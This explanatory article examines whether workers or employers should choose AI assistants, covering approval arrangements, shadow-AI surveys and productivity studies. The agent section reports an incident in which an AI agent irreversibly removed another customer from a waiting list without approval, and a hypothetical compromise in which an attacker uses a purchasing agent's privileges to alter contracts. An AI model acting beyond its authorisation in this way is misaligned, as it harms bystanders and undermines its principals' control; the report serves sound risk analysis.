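# Who should choose a worker's AI assistant: the worker or the organization

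## What is being chosen and who can choose it

An AI assistant is a product that runs on an AI model and helps a worker with tasks, such as a chatbot, a coding tool or a program that takes notes in meetings. The model is the trained AI system inside the product, and one assistant may offer several models. Employers have faced the question of who picks these products since ChatGPT's public release in November 2022, and some have never settled it. Under worker choice, which researchers often call self-selection, the worker selects the assistant or the model. Under assignment, a manager, the IT department or an executive decides. The dispute over the two approaches concerns productivity, security and how much say workers should have over their tools.

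A US Senate aide who wants an AI assistant to summarize two hundred letters from constituents first needs a product. In March 2026 the Senate's chief information officer approved three for use with Senate data, in a memo that 404 Media published: Microsoft Copilot Chat, which is free to every employee, and Google's Gemini Chat and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, which both require a Senate licence. Each employee gets one licence. The product may offer several models, some quick and some slower and more capable, so the aide or somebody else has to choose a model too. Somebody also has to decide which data the assistant may receive. The letters contain names, home addresses and sometimes accounts of illness or debt, and the approval covers the Senate's own version of ChatGPT, not an account that the aide opened at home. Finally, somebody has to decide what the assistant may do unasked. It might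 only return a summary, or, with other settings and more access, it might open the mailbox, sort the letters and answer some of them.

Vendors already let administrators make these decisions separately. Companies that buy GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, can control its features, agents and models individually and block its access to certain content. Someone who knows only that a company's developers have Copilot therefore knows rather little about what they use.

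### Who makes each decision

More than one party can decide which assistant a worker uses, and they may disagree. Representative Anna Paulina Luna told The Washington Post that she likes the chatbot Grok better but that her staffer prefers Claude, and that she would not "knock him for that", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Luna left the choice to her staffer, but the House also decides which assistants are cleared for official work. Its list includes Claude, Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini. The Senate's list omits Claude, so a Senate aide could not make the same choice. Neither list includes Grok, according to the Inquirer.

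IT and security departments control workers' AI settings. The owner of a large GitHub account can force a model on or off for everyone, or let each organization inside the company decide, according to GitHub's instructions for administrators. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the policies that administrators install on a company laptop override the worker's own settings, according to VS Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*.

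Purchasing staff influence the choice because the plan they buy determines which models are available. On some plans, the vendor's software picks the model. GitHub, for example, offers only automatic selection on Copilot Free and Copilot Student. A purchase made for other reasons can also determine which assistant workers get. In PYMNTS's *The AI You’re Given vs. the AI You Chose*, Karen Webster calls Microsoft's Copilot the "sanctioned default" because it comes with a licence the company already owns and has passed its security review.

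Executives can overrule everyone below them. In November 2025, Amazon told its engineers in an internal memo that it did not plan to support additional AI development tools from other companies, and steered them towards Kiro, a coding assistant that Amazon makes and sells. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) gives the text. Meta and Microsoft have been working to cut their employees' use of Claude, according to The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic's Claude*.

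### Four arrangements

Most of what organizations do falls into one of four arrangements, which differ in how much they leave to the worker.

When an organization assigns one assistant, it picks a product, gives it to everyone in a role and approves nothing else. The worker can decide only whether to use it.

With a default and exceptions, the organization picks a product but lets workers ask for another. In early 2026, for example, Amazon preferred Kiro for production code (code that runs in live products) and required teams to get formal approval to use Claude Code instead, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*. Workers' freedom under this arrangement depends almost entirely on how exceptions are handled. The default is close to open choice if approval takes a day, but effectively an assignment if it takes six months.

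With a menu, the organization approves a list and the worker selects from it. The Senate's three products make a menu, though a tight one, since an aide with a single licence can't keep both Gemini and ChatGPT and compare them week by week. (If the aide's office allocates the licence, the office has the menu and the aide has an assignment.)

With free choice, the worker may use any assistant, and the organization sets only general rules about data, law and spending. GitHub supports something close to this for models. Where the settings permit it, developers can connect Copilot to a model they choose, including one that runs on their own machine.

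An organization can use different arrangements for different decisions. A company might assign the product, offer a menu of models inside it and forbid the assistant from acting without a human's approval. It can also change arrangements. Tangermann reported in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* that by May 2026 Amazon was opening Claude and OpenAI's Codex to its staff after repeated requests.

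None of the arrangements guarantees adoption, meaning that workers use an assistant and keep using it. A company can give ten thousand people access to a chatbot and find that a few hundred open it.

### Choosing against a rule, or without one

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the organization's approval. The term comes from shadow IT, which is hardware or software that employees use without formal approval from the IT department. Canale and Soulis (2026) note in *Detecting Shadow AI* that employees who use shadow AI are rarely malicious. They mostly want to get their work done, and the central department works more slowly than they do.

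The term "shadow AI" covers two different situations. In one, the worker breaks an existing rule, say by pasting a contract into a chatbot that the employer has banned. In the other, the employer never made a rule, and the worker chose a tool without one. MIT Sloan's *What leaders should know about ’bring your own AI’* uses the phrase "Bring Your Own AI" for employees who turn to unapproved public tools for work tasks, which includes both situations. The difference affects what an employer should do next, because a worker who ignores a rule gives some evidence that the rule suits the job badly or that nobody explained it, while a worker without a rule shows only that the employer has been slow to make one. Surveys suggest that shadow AI is common and that many people keep quiet about it.

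Free choice and shadow AI can look identical on a worker's screen, but under free choice the organization has accepted the risk and can set conditions.

Shadow AI also means that practice in the office may differ from written policy. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that management's regulations take effect only as far as people adopt them in everyday work, and that conventions among colleagues govern much of what people do. If that is right, an employer who compares assignment with worker choice is partly comparing written policies rather than what workers would do. Under assignment, some workers would use the assigned tool, some would use nothing and others would use something else on their phones.

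### Three considerations

Three considerations recur in arguments about who should choose: who knows the work, how the worker's aims differ from the organization's, and who is harmed by a bad choice.

At first sight, the worker seems better placed to choose, because they know the work. The chooser is looking for fit, meaning how much an assistant improves a particular worker's results on their tasks compared with the alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one employee drafts contracts and another cleans data. Assistant A saves the contract drafter 30 minutes a day and the data cleaner 10, and assistant B does the reverse. Giving both workers A saves 40 minutes a day in total. Letting each worker choose saves 60 if both pick the better assistant for their work, but only 20 if both pick the worse one. If instead both assistants save everybody about 20 minutes, who chooses hardly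 matters for output, and the employer may as well take the cheaper or safer one.

Letting workers choose improves output only if how well an assistant fits varies a good deal between people, and if people can tell which one fits them. A contract drafter knows which clauses cause trouble and which mistakes a client will forgive, and nobody in the IT department does. But someone who has used only one chatbot for a year cannot compare it with four others, whereas an IT department that has heard from fifty teams perhaps can. Herrmann counts the flexible use of tools as part of a worker's autonomy, alongside decision-making and coordination with others. That is a reason to value the choice even where it adds nothing to output, and it should be weighed separately from who chooses better.

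Employers, too, can have aims other than finding the tool that best suits the work. When Amazon steered its engineers to Kiro, it was also promoting a product it sells, and it told them in the same memo that it used their feedback to improve its products. Amazon has also invested $8 billion in Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Microsoft and Meta have been directing staff towards their own tools as well, as Kanchwala reported in *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*. Such a choice might serve the company well and still give an engineer a worse tool for the task. Most employers don't sell AI, but they care about price, having one contract instead of six, and avoiding blame, all of which are separate from how well a tool suits the work.

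Workers may prefer the chatbot they already use at home, or the one that will look best in their next job application, and they seldom see what it costs. Economists have a formal theory of delegation for cases like this, where the better-informed party wants something slightly different from the party who could overrule it.

A bad choice often harms someone who took no part in making it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they worked with. They point out that the person using a system may not have chosen how much autonomy it has, may not benefit from it and may not be formally responsible for what follows. They use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where workers stay accountable for outcomes although the authority to decide has moved to the AI. In their banking example,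 a loan officer must explain to a customer a refusal issued by an automated system. The systems in their study were mostly diagnostic aids, lending software and shift schedulers introduced by the workplace, so the interviews do not directly concern people who pick their own chatbot. The idea still applies to chatbots. If an employer assigns an assistant that invents legal citations and then disciplines the lawyer who filed them, the lawyer takes the blame for the employer's choice.

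One response is to hold whoever chooses the AI responsible for the results. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure information systems, has published the view that security staff should set the guardrails while the department that uses the AI owns the risk. For example, a marketing department that builds customer profiles with AI would be responsible for those profiles. This works when the department bears the loss, but less well when the loss falls on a customer whose records have leaked, because the worker and the manager then have less reason to be careful. In that case, a limit set by the organization is easier to defend.

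### Why agents raise the stakes

An agent is an assistant that takes actions itself, such as running commands, sending email or changing files. Canale and Soulis distinguish it from a chatbot: "A chatbot answers; an agent acts." An agent works in a loop. The model produces text, and the surrounding software treats part of it as an instruction and carries it out with a tool, such as a command line, a web browser or the file system. The result goes back to the model, which produces the next step. On a worker's laptop, the tool normally runs with the worker's own permissions.

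Most of the harm a chatbot can do depends on a person, who has to believe a wrong answer or paste in confidential text. With an agent, that human check is weaker or absent, so the most important decision is what the assistant may do without asking, which hardly arises for a plain chatbot. A worker who can read everything in the sales database and installs an agent has in effect decided that the agent can read it too, though nobody considered whether the worker should be able to pass on that access.

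In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom treat the size of the risk from an AI agent as depending on its permissions. They describe an imagined company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only on the day the agent starts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did all of it. The agencies advise organizations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. The organization made the mistake here, but a careful worker could have made the same one. Having the organization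 assign the assistant does not remove the risk, but it puts the permissions in one place where somebody can review them.

An agent can cause harm without an attacker, including to people who had no part in choosing it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an incident in which an agent pursued its user's request in a way the user had not intended. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, the agent, among other things, removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not undo.

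### What kind of evidence there is

An experiment would be the obvious way to settle whether workers or organizations choose better. A company would let a random half of its workers pick from a set of assistants, assign assistants from the same set to the other half, and compare the results some months later. Such experiments are scarce, and most of the available research addresses a related question instead.

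Some studies compare having an assistant with having none. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) centres on an experiment from August 2024 in which Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, randomly gave an AI agent to 302 of 647 customer service workers and left the rest to handle their chats alone. The workers did not choose, so the experiment can measure the effect of an assigned agent but not what choice would have added. Other studies compare models with one another. Synology's *Choosing the right AI model for work* describes an experiment in which the company, which makes data storage systems, randomly gave participating employees one of four models each week for four weeks without telling them which. The design offers evidence on whether different models suit different workers, but it deliberately removes the brand loyalty and habit that would shape a real choice.

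Surveys seem to address the question most directly, because they can compare people who picked their own assistant with people whose employer picked for them. But they are also the most prone to selection effects, where results differ because different kinds of people chose different tools. Webster concedes that workers in the PYMNTS data who sought out a particular assistant may already have been more productivity-minded.

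An employer who wants an answer now must therefore piece one together from studies of how much fit varies, experiments on how well workers and managers judge it, records of what people do when they are dissatisfied with the approved tool, and reports of what went wrong when nobody was checking.

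## Finding out which assistants workers already use

An employer that wants to assign AI assistants, or let workers choose them, needs to know which ones its staff already use. Purchasing records cover only what the company bought, so they leave out the free chatbot on a paralegal's phone and the note-taker a salesman connected to his work calendar. Asking management has much the same weakness. In *AI Economy in Ireland 2026*, a Trinity College Dublin study in association with Microsoft Ireland, about 43% of private-sector organizations and 36% of public ones reported AI tools in active use. Those percentages count organizations that have put tools in place, and people in the other organizations may well be using AI too.

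### Records and interviews

Network logs list the web addresses that company laptops contact, so an administrator can count how many machines opened a chatbot's site last week. But the address alone doesn't show whether a visit to ChatGPT came from a worker on the company's paid plan, the same worker on a personal account, or someone reading the price list. This gap is large if Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, is right that 67% of AI activity at companies runs through personal accounts on platforms those companies have licensed, a figure reported in Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026). The logs also leave out phones and home computers. Half of the office workers surveyed for PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) had used a personal device to do work with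 AI.

Sign-in logs record who opened the approved assistant through the company's login system, and when. They measure adoption well but mostly miss shadow AI, because workers using personal accounts don't go through the company login. Low use can still be a hint, since a team with forty licences and three active users either doesn't want an assistant or has found another one.

Many AI products ask people to connect a work Google or Microsoft account and let the product read their calendar, mailbox or files. When a worker agrees, the account system stores a grant, which lists the app, the worker and what the app may do. An administrator can see every grant in the company. These grants are the first record to check for agents and note-takers, because those products need access to do anything useful. The grants don't show workers who only paste text into an assistant in the browser. They also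 overstate current use, because a grant can remain for years after the worker stops using the app.

Expense claims show paid subscriptions, including the ones a team leader bought for six people under the heading "software". They don't show free versions or subscriptions people pay for themselves. In a survey by the security company BlackFog, also reported by Human Resources Director, 58% of employees who use unapproved tools relied on free versions.

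Workers can explain in interviews what task they used the assistant for, what they tried first and why they gave up on it, none of which is in any record. Fifteen or twenty interviews across different jobs will turn up most of the common reasons but can't show what percentage of workers share each one. The answers also depend on who asks, and workers will probably say very little to an interviewer from security who could open a disciplinary case.

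Surveys can show what percentage of workers use each assistant, provided the questions fit how people work. According to IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?*, a study the company sponsored found that 80% of American office workers used AI in their jobs but only 22% relied exclusively on their employer's tools. A form that lets each person tick only one assistant will therefore misdescribe many people. It is better to ask which assistants they used in the past month, for which tasks, and through whose account.

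### What the 2026 surveys counted

In published surveys from 2026, the share of workers who use unapproved AI ranges from a third to three quarters. All the surveys compared here come from companies with something to sell.

PagerDuty, which hired Wakefield Research to run its survey, sells software for handling IT failures, increasingly with AI agents. In the company's press release, its chief technology officer urges executives to "redirect that energy into proven platforms". Ricoh sells workplace technology, and the headline of its press release, *Businesses face added productivity, governance and security challenges with disconnected workplace technology* (2026), describes a problem that its products address. Canadian HR Reporter's *Why do employees keep turning to shadow AI?* (2026) includes the AI figures from Ricoh's survey. WalkMe sells software that guides employees through other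 software. Knowles (2026), in *Workers bypass AI as trust gap widens, WalkMe warns*, describes WalkMe's sample, and Data Centre Solutions reports its results on unapproved tools. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) covers two more surveys, one from Okta, which sells login security, and one from Resume Now, a career platform. Lenovo, the computer maker, surveyed employees for a series on AI at work, which Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* summarizes. Thomson Reuters, which published the *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), sells software to lawyers and accountants.

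| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume Now | 1,020 employees, May 2026 | Using AI tools for work that the worker found personally | 76% |
| PagerDuty | 1,250 office staff outside IT, at firms with revenue of $500 million or more, in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US, April 2026 | Ever using AI at work while believing company policy forbade it | 66% of those who had ever used AI for work |
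| Okta | Workers | Using AI tools the employer hasn't approved | 52% |
| Ricoh | Workers | Using non-approved AI tools at least monthly to get work done quickly | 45% |
| WalkMe | 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, at firms of 1,000 or more | Using non-approved AI tools in the past 30 days | 45% of employees |
| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, at organizations of 1,000 or more, December 2025 and January 2026 | Using AI without IT oversight | Up to a third |
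| Thomson Reuters | Professionals | Relying on AI that the organization hasn't officially approved | A third |

Much of the spread comes from different denominators. PagerDuty's two thirds is a share of people who have used AI for work, although its press release reports it as "two-thirds of office professionals". In WalkMe's survey, 33% of workers had not used AI at all in the previous 30 days. If the 45% who used a non-approved tool all belong to the remaining 67%, they also make up about two thirds of recent AI users. The two surveys may therefore describe fairly similar workplaces, even though their headline figures are about twenty points apart. The match is partly coincidence, because PagerDuty counted use at any time in the past and WalkMe counted only one month.

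The period each survey covered explains some of the remaining difference. PagerDuty's figure includes someone who pasted a paragraph into ChatGPT once in 2023, but the monthly figures do not. Ricoh and WalkMe both counted use over about a month, and both found 45%. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) gave the Ricoh result as half of workers.

The definitions of unapproved use differ too. PagerDuty's respondents believed that they were breaking a rule. Resume Now's respondents had found their own tools, which breaks no rule if the employer never made one, and 52% of them said that their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. The 76% is therefore a poor estimate of rule-breaking. Even a precise question would leave some workers guessing, since 34% of employees in WalkMe's survey were unclear about which tools their employer had approved.

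Sampling error matters less than these problems. PagerDuty gives a margin of 2.8 points for its whole sample and about 6 for each country with 250 respondents, so chance could easily produce the gap between the 63% in its UK report and the 70% in its Australian one. More surprisingly, 48% of PagerDuty's rule-breakers said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. That would be nearly a third of everyone in the survey who has used AI for work, whereas only 21% of workers in WalkMe's survey reported ever having had a warning about AI policy, according to Fortune (2026). It seems likelier that some respondents counted a general reminder as a formal consequence than that large firms discipline so many people.

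An employer with no figures of its own might reasonably guess that between a third and a half of its office staff used an unapproved AI tool in the past month. Survey sponsors benefit from a high number, while respondents have reasons not to admit using these tools, and it is hard to know how far the two biases cancel out.

### What changes when someone is watching

People may also use AI differently once they know that somebody can see it, which would distort logs as well as surveys. David Almog, an economist at Northwestern University, tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2026). In July 2025 he hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, for a half-hour job that paid $10. One later withdrew their data. Each freelancer sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or oven. After answering each one, they saw an AI's recommendation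 and could switch to it if it differed from their own answer. Almog told everyone that the AI was right 85% of the time.

The freelancers also knew that a human resources specialist would score them, and that the scores would guide which 30% of them got a second job at double the pay. Almog varied what the specialist could see. For 150 workers, the specialist saw only the percentage of correct final answers. For another 150, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. For the last 149, the specialist saw both figures and had Almog's assurance that every candidate had a strong record on the platform, and the workers knew about this assurance. Everyone knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate the worker would be in another session of the same task with the same AI.

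Workers switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of images when their reliance on it was hidden and on 26.2% when it was visible. On images where the worker and the AI disagreed, the rate fell from 64% to 56%. Final accuracy dropped from 79.1% to 76.4%, and the share of workers who beat the AI's own 85% fell from 24.7% to 18.5%. Observed workers spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better. They also didn't become more selective about which recommendations to reject. Almog got about the same fall in accuracy by randomly overriding 14% of the accepted recommendations in the data from the unobserved group.

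Almog's model shows why someone would knowingly give a worse answer. In the model, *p* is the worker's confidence in their own answer, and *κ* is the probability that the AI is right. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches to the AI's answer whenever *p* is below *κ*. If the evaluator penalizes workers for relying on AI, the worker switches only when *p* is below *κ* − *λ*, where *λ* is the penalty for one more switch, measured in units of accuracy. When *p* falls between the two thresholds, the worker keeps an answer that is less likely to be right than the AI's.

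In an experiment by Almog, evaluators did penalize workers for relying on AI. The evaluators were 93 returning workers who had themselves been evaluated under the same arrangement a short time before. They scored 20 profiles of other workers and were paid partly according to how well the colleague they were matched with performed. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by 1 point, and an extra percentage point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36, so *λ* is about 0.36. If *κ* is 0.85, a worker who expected this penalty would keep any answer they were more than 49% sure of.

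The assurance about workers' records made no difference. Workers often remarked that it raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. They seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. When Almog let them pick a trait for their public feedback, 25.8% of workers who had heard that the feedback would also mention their AI use chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 11.9% of the unobserved group. The effect does not depend on money. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) ran the same task with 220 online participants, half of whom expected a researcher to go over their AI use in a video call of a minute or two. Nothing was at stake in the review, yet their AI use fell by 4.5 percentage points and their accuracy by 2.7.

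Almog's study is only indirect evidence about hidden AI use in offices. He supplied the AI and permitted it, and his workers could not conceal their use, so they could look less dependent on it only by depending on it less. An office worker can instead ask the same question on a phone. An employer that shows managers each person's AI use should therefore expect some people to use less and others to hide their use, and both will appear in its logs as a fall. The effect was also moderate. Most of the switching continued under observation, so embarrassment on this scale could explain some hidden use but hardly all of it. Workers who use AI against the rules also have a fear that Almog's workers did not. And labelling images for a stranger is very different from holding a permanent job under a boss who praises AI, where people might exaggerate their use instead. Almog's model allows for that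 case, and accuracy suffers there too.

### Asking without requiring a confession

Estimates of AI use within the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2025) asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers'. Reported use was about 30 points higher for peers, according to KQED, which adds that students may be under-reporting their own use, overestimating other people's, or both. A staff survey can similarly ask "How many of your ten closest colleagues use a tool that isn't on the list?", though respondents may overestimate their colleagues' use. The bias may run in a different direction at work. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggested that employers who want AI used might get over-reporting, and Imas agreed that context matters.

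A list experiment can estimate how many workers use unapproved AI tools without asking them to guess about their colleagues. In an invented example, a company splits 2,000 staff at random into two halves. One half reads four harmless statements, such as "I usually eat lunch at my desk" and "I cycle to work", and reports only how many are true of them. The other half does the same with a fifth statement added, "I use AI tools for work that the company hasn't approved". Nobody says which statements apply, so workers can count the fifth without openly admitting to it. The first half averages 2.1 and the second 2.5. Because the halves were chosen at random, their harmless habits should be similar, so the difference of 0.4 implies that 40% of staff use unapproved tools. If the company then asks the first half directly and only 25% admit to it, about three in eight users don't admit it when asked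 directly.

This method is less precise than a direct question. If individual counts vary with a standard deviation of about 1, the 40% estimate has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way with 1,000 people in each half. With 200 in each half, the margin is about 20 points, so the true figure could be between 20% and 60%. That range includes the 25% who admitted it, so a firm of 400 people could not show by this method that anyone was hiding anything. A direct question to 1,000 people has a margin of under 3 points, but some of them may not answer truthfully.

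The arithmetic also assumes that adding the fifth statement doesn't change how people count the other four, and that people include it honestly. Anyone who answers "five" reveals that every statement applies to them, so at least one of the other four should be something almost nobody does. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of ways to reduce this kind of misreporting, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn that such methods can fail by confusing people or by making a subject seem more sensitive than it did before. Putting a statement about AI policy among statements about lunch may well do both. Even when the method works, it gives only a percentage, so the product names have to come from the connected-app records and the interviews.

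### Why workers go outside the approved list

"It's faster" is the most common reason workers give for their choice of assistant, and the least useful to an employer, because it may mean that no approved tool exists, that the approved one is bad, or that a request for a better one has been pending for months. An interviewer can tell these apart by asking what the worker tried first.

If workers tried no approved assistant because there wasn't one, the employer should approve one. This is apparently common. In Resume Now's survey, 41% of workers said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance. Warning these workers would be pointless unless the employer also offered them an alternative.

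Other workers have an approved assistant but find it worse than another. In Ricoh's survey, 53% said they used unapproved tools because the approved ones create extra work and friction, and 44% of PagerDuty's respondents had used AI to get around the limits of tools their company had approved. An organization can respond by finding out which task the approved assistant handles badly and comparing it on that task with the one the worker prefers. Sometimes the cause is a setting that an administrator switched off, and no new product is needed. Emmanuelle Vaast, a management scholar at McGill University, told Canadian HR Reporter that meeting every request would be a mistake. A tool that speeds up one person's work can leave colleagues with more to check and rework, which the person asking for it may not notice.

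Slow approval needs a different remedy, because the right product may already be under review. Thomson Reuters found more unapproved use among professionals who think their organization is moving too slowly. Vaast blames the usual arrangement, in which IT decides, concentrates on security and can't always anticipate what people need. She would also involve HR staff and employees. A published deadline for decisions would help too, as would an interim answer such as "yes, but no client data". The employer can check whether slow approval is one of the reasons for unapproved use by counting last year's requests and the days it took to answer each one.

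Some workers also avoid the approved assistant because they fear being watched. A worker may have a good approved assistant and still take a basic question to a private chatbot, because the approved one keeps a record under their name. A third of the AI users in PagerDuty's survey gave avoiding scrutiny from managers as a reason they would hide their use. In a survey by Laserfiche, which sells document-management software, 49% of Americans who use AI at work kept it to themselves, and one of their worries was that others would think them lazy (Security Today, 2025). A better assistant won't bring these workers back. Almog's experiment suggests that reassurance from managers won't do much either, since it failed there and reliance on AI stayed up only when the evaluator could not see AI use. An employer can copy that condition in part by keeping security logs away from the people who write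 performance reviews, giving managers only team totals, and telling staff who can read what.

Some workers don't know the rule. A short, easy-to-find list of approved tools solves most of that problem, and threats work poorly. In WalkMe's survey, 78% of executives said they intended to act on unapproved use, and 62% also thought concern about it was overstated compared with the risk of using too little AI.

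Executives write the rules but seem readier than their staff to get around them. According to Teramind, 69% of senior leaders put speed before security when they use AI tools, against 37% of frontline staff. However, its stated sample is 300 enterprise security leaders, so it is unclear how the company learned what frontline staff think. PagerDuty's survey has a clearer sample and found a smaller gap in the same direction. In that survey, 46% of senior leaders would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk a refusal, against 39% of all respondents, and 81% of respondents believed that different rules apply to leaders. A chief executive, unlike an analyst, may have the authority to accept a risk on the company's behalf. But the executive's mailbox also holds salary reviews and acquisition plans, so a review of connected apps should start with the most senior accounts.

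## Judging which assistant suits which worker

A worker who says their own chatbot is faster may be wrong, and so may a manager who says the approved assistant is good enough for the whole team. Researchers have tested both kinds of judgment, usually by measuring how much AI helps particular people and comparing the result with what someone predicted or felt.

### Workers' sense of their own speed

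*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test, run by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the strongest models.

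Before starting, the programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and on average they expected AI to cut the time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The trial also tests worker choice, because on the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, the programmers could use any tool or none. If they had used AI only where it saved time, they should have finished these tasks at least as quickly, on average, as they would have without it. Screen recordings show that they used AI on about five in six of these tasks, and on average they lost time.

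The programmers' forecasts correlated with the real times at about 0.6, with or without AI, so they had a reasonable sense of which tasks would take longer. They misjudged how much difference AI made, which is much harder to see because a programmer does each task only once, either with AI or without it. In the recordings, programmers using AI spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time prompting, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing. Typing less feels like progress, and short waits are easy to forget.

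After the study, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that this was only because the programmers misjudged their speed, and some programmers told them that working with AI took less effort. Easier work benefits the programmer, but the employer pays for the extra time.

The slowdown has probably disappeared. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, as programmers were taking up agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both margins of error range from a clear saving to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks the true saving is larger, because the experiment missed programmers and tasks likely to benefit most from AI. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half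 their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

This suggests that programmers have firm views on where AI helps, and they are probably right when the gap is as wide as 2 hours versus 20. But the experiment could not time the tasks they felt surest about.

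METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. They reported a median threefold gain in speed and a gain of between 1.4 and 2 times in the value of their work. The two can differ because AI makes some tasks so quick that people do them although they matter little, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that needed only a chart. The larger answers may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, and METR, which could look at public work by two of them, judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 result. The sample came largely from METR's contacts and from cold emails that about 2% of people answered, so the results are weak evidence about office workers in general.

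### Tasks that look alike

A worker can know the work well without knowing where an assistant will fail at it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports evidence for this from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which used GPT-4 as it stood in mid-2023. The "frontier" is the boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly. It is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a consultant can fall on opposite sides of it.

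Senior people at the firm designed the tasks to resemble the consultants' usual work. About half the consultants developed ideas for a new product through 18 tasks, all of which GPT-4 could handle. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. The other 373 consultants worked on a business problem using figures and interviews. The researchers had chosen this problem because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. They randomly assigned these consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

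| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting introduction | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

A consultant who judged GPT-4 by speed and by how well the recommendation read would have concluded that it was a great help. The group that also got a short lesson in prompting did worst. Its gap from the other AI group could just barely be due to chance, but there is no sign that the lesson taught people which tasks GPT-4 could handle. A partner reading the finished recommendations could not have judged any better than the consultants, because the AI groups gave more wrong answers than the group without AI but wrote more coherent recommendations.

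GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models may well solve that problem. But newer models differ in which tasks they get wrong, and the new limits aren't obvious, so workers have to relearn an assistant's weaknesses after each upgrade. That is a reason to discount a confident opinion from someone who last used the assistant a year ago.

### Knowing when to overrule the assistant

How much an assistant helps depends partly on when the worker follows it. Workers who trust their own answers too much overrule good advice, and those who trust them too little accept bad advice. The benefit from AI therefore ought to depend on calibration, meaning how closely people's beliefs about their own ability match their real ability. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested this idea on 732 Americans recruited online.

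Each participant looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that the person was over 21. The researchers randomly gave 493 participants an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was an age-guessing model from 2018, not a chatbot. Participants knew it did better than the average person but worse than the best.

Calibration compares a participant's confidence with their accuracy. A participant who gives an 80% or a 20% probability that the person in a photograph is at least 21 is 80% confident either way, because the second answer means being 80% sure that the person is under 21. Net confidence is the participant's average confidence over all the photographs minus the share they got right. A participant who is 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time is over-confident by 15 points. Calibration is the size of that gap with a minus sign in front, so zero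 is perfect and this participant scores −15. About four in five participants were over-confident when working alone, and on average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points.

The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5% to 72.4%. It helped weaker participants more. Among people of equal ability, it gave more help to those who judged their own ability more accurately, by about 1.4 points for each standard deviation of that accuracy. These estimates imply a gain of nearly 10 points for someone who is weak at the task and knows it, and under 3 points for someone who is good at it but misjudges how good.

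The model was better than 94% of the participants, yet 68% of the people who had its help did worse than if they had copied its answers every time. Less confident people lost more on photographs where the AI was wrong, and more confident people lost more where it was right.

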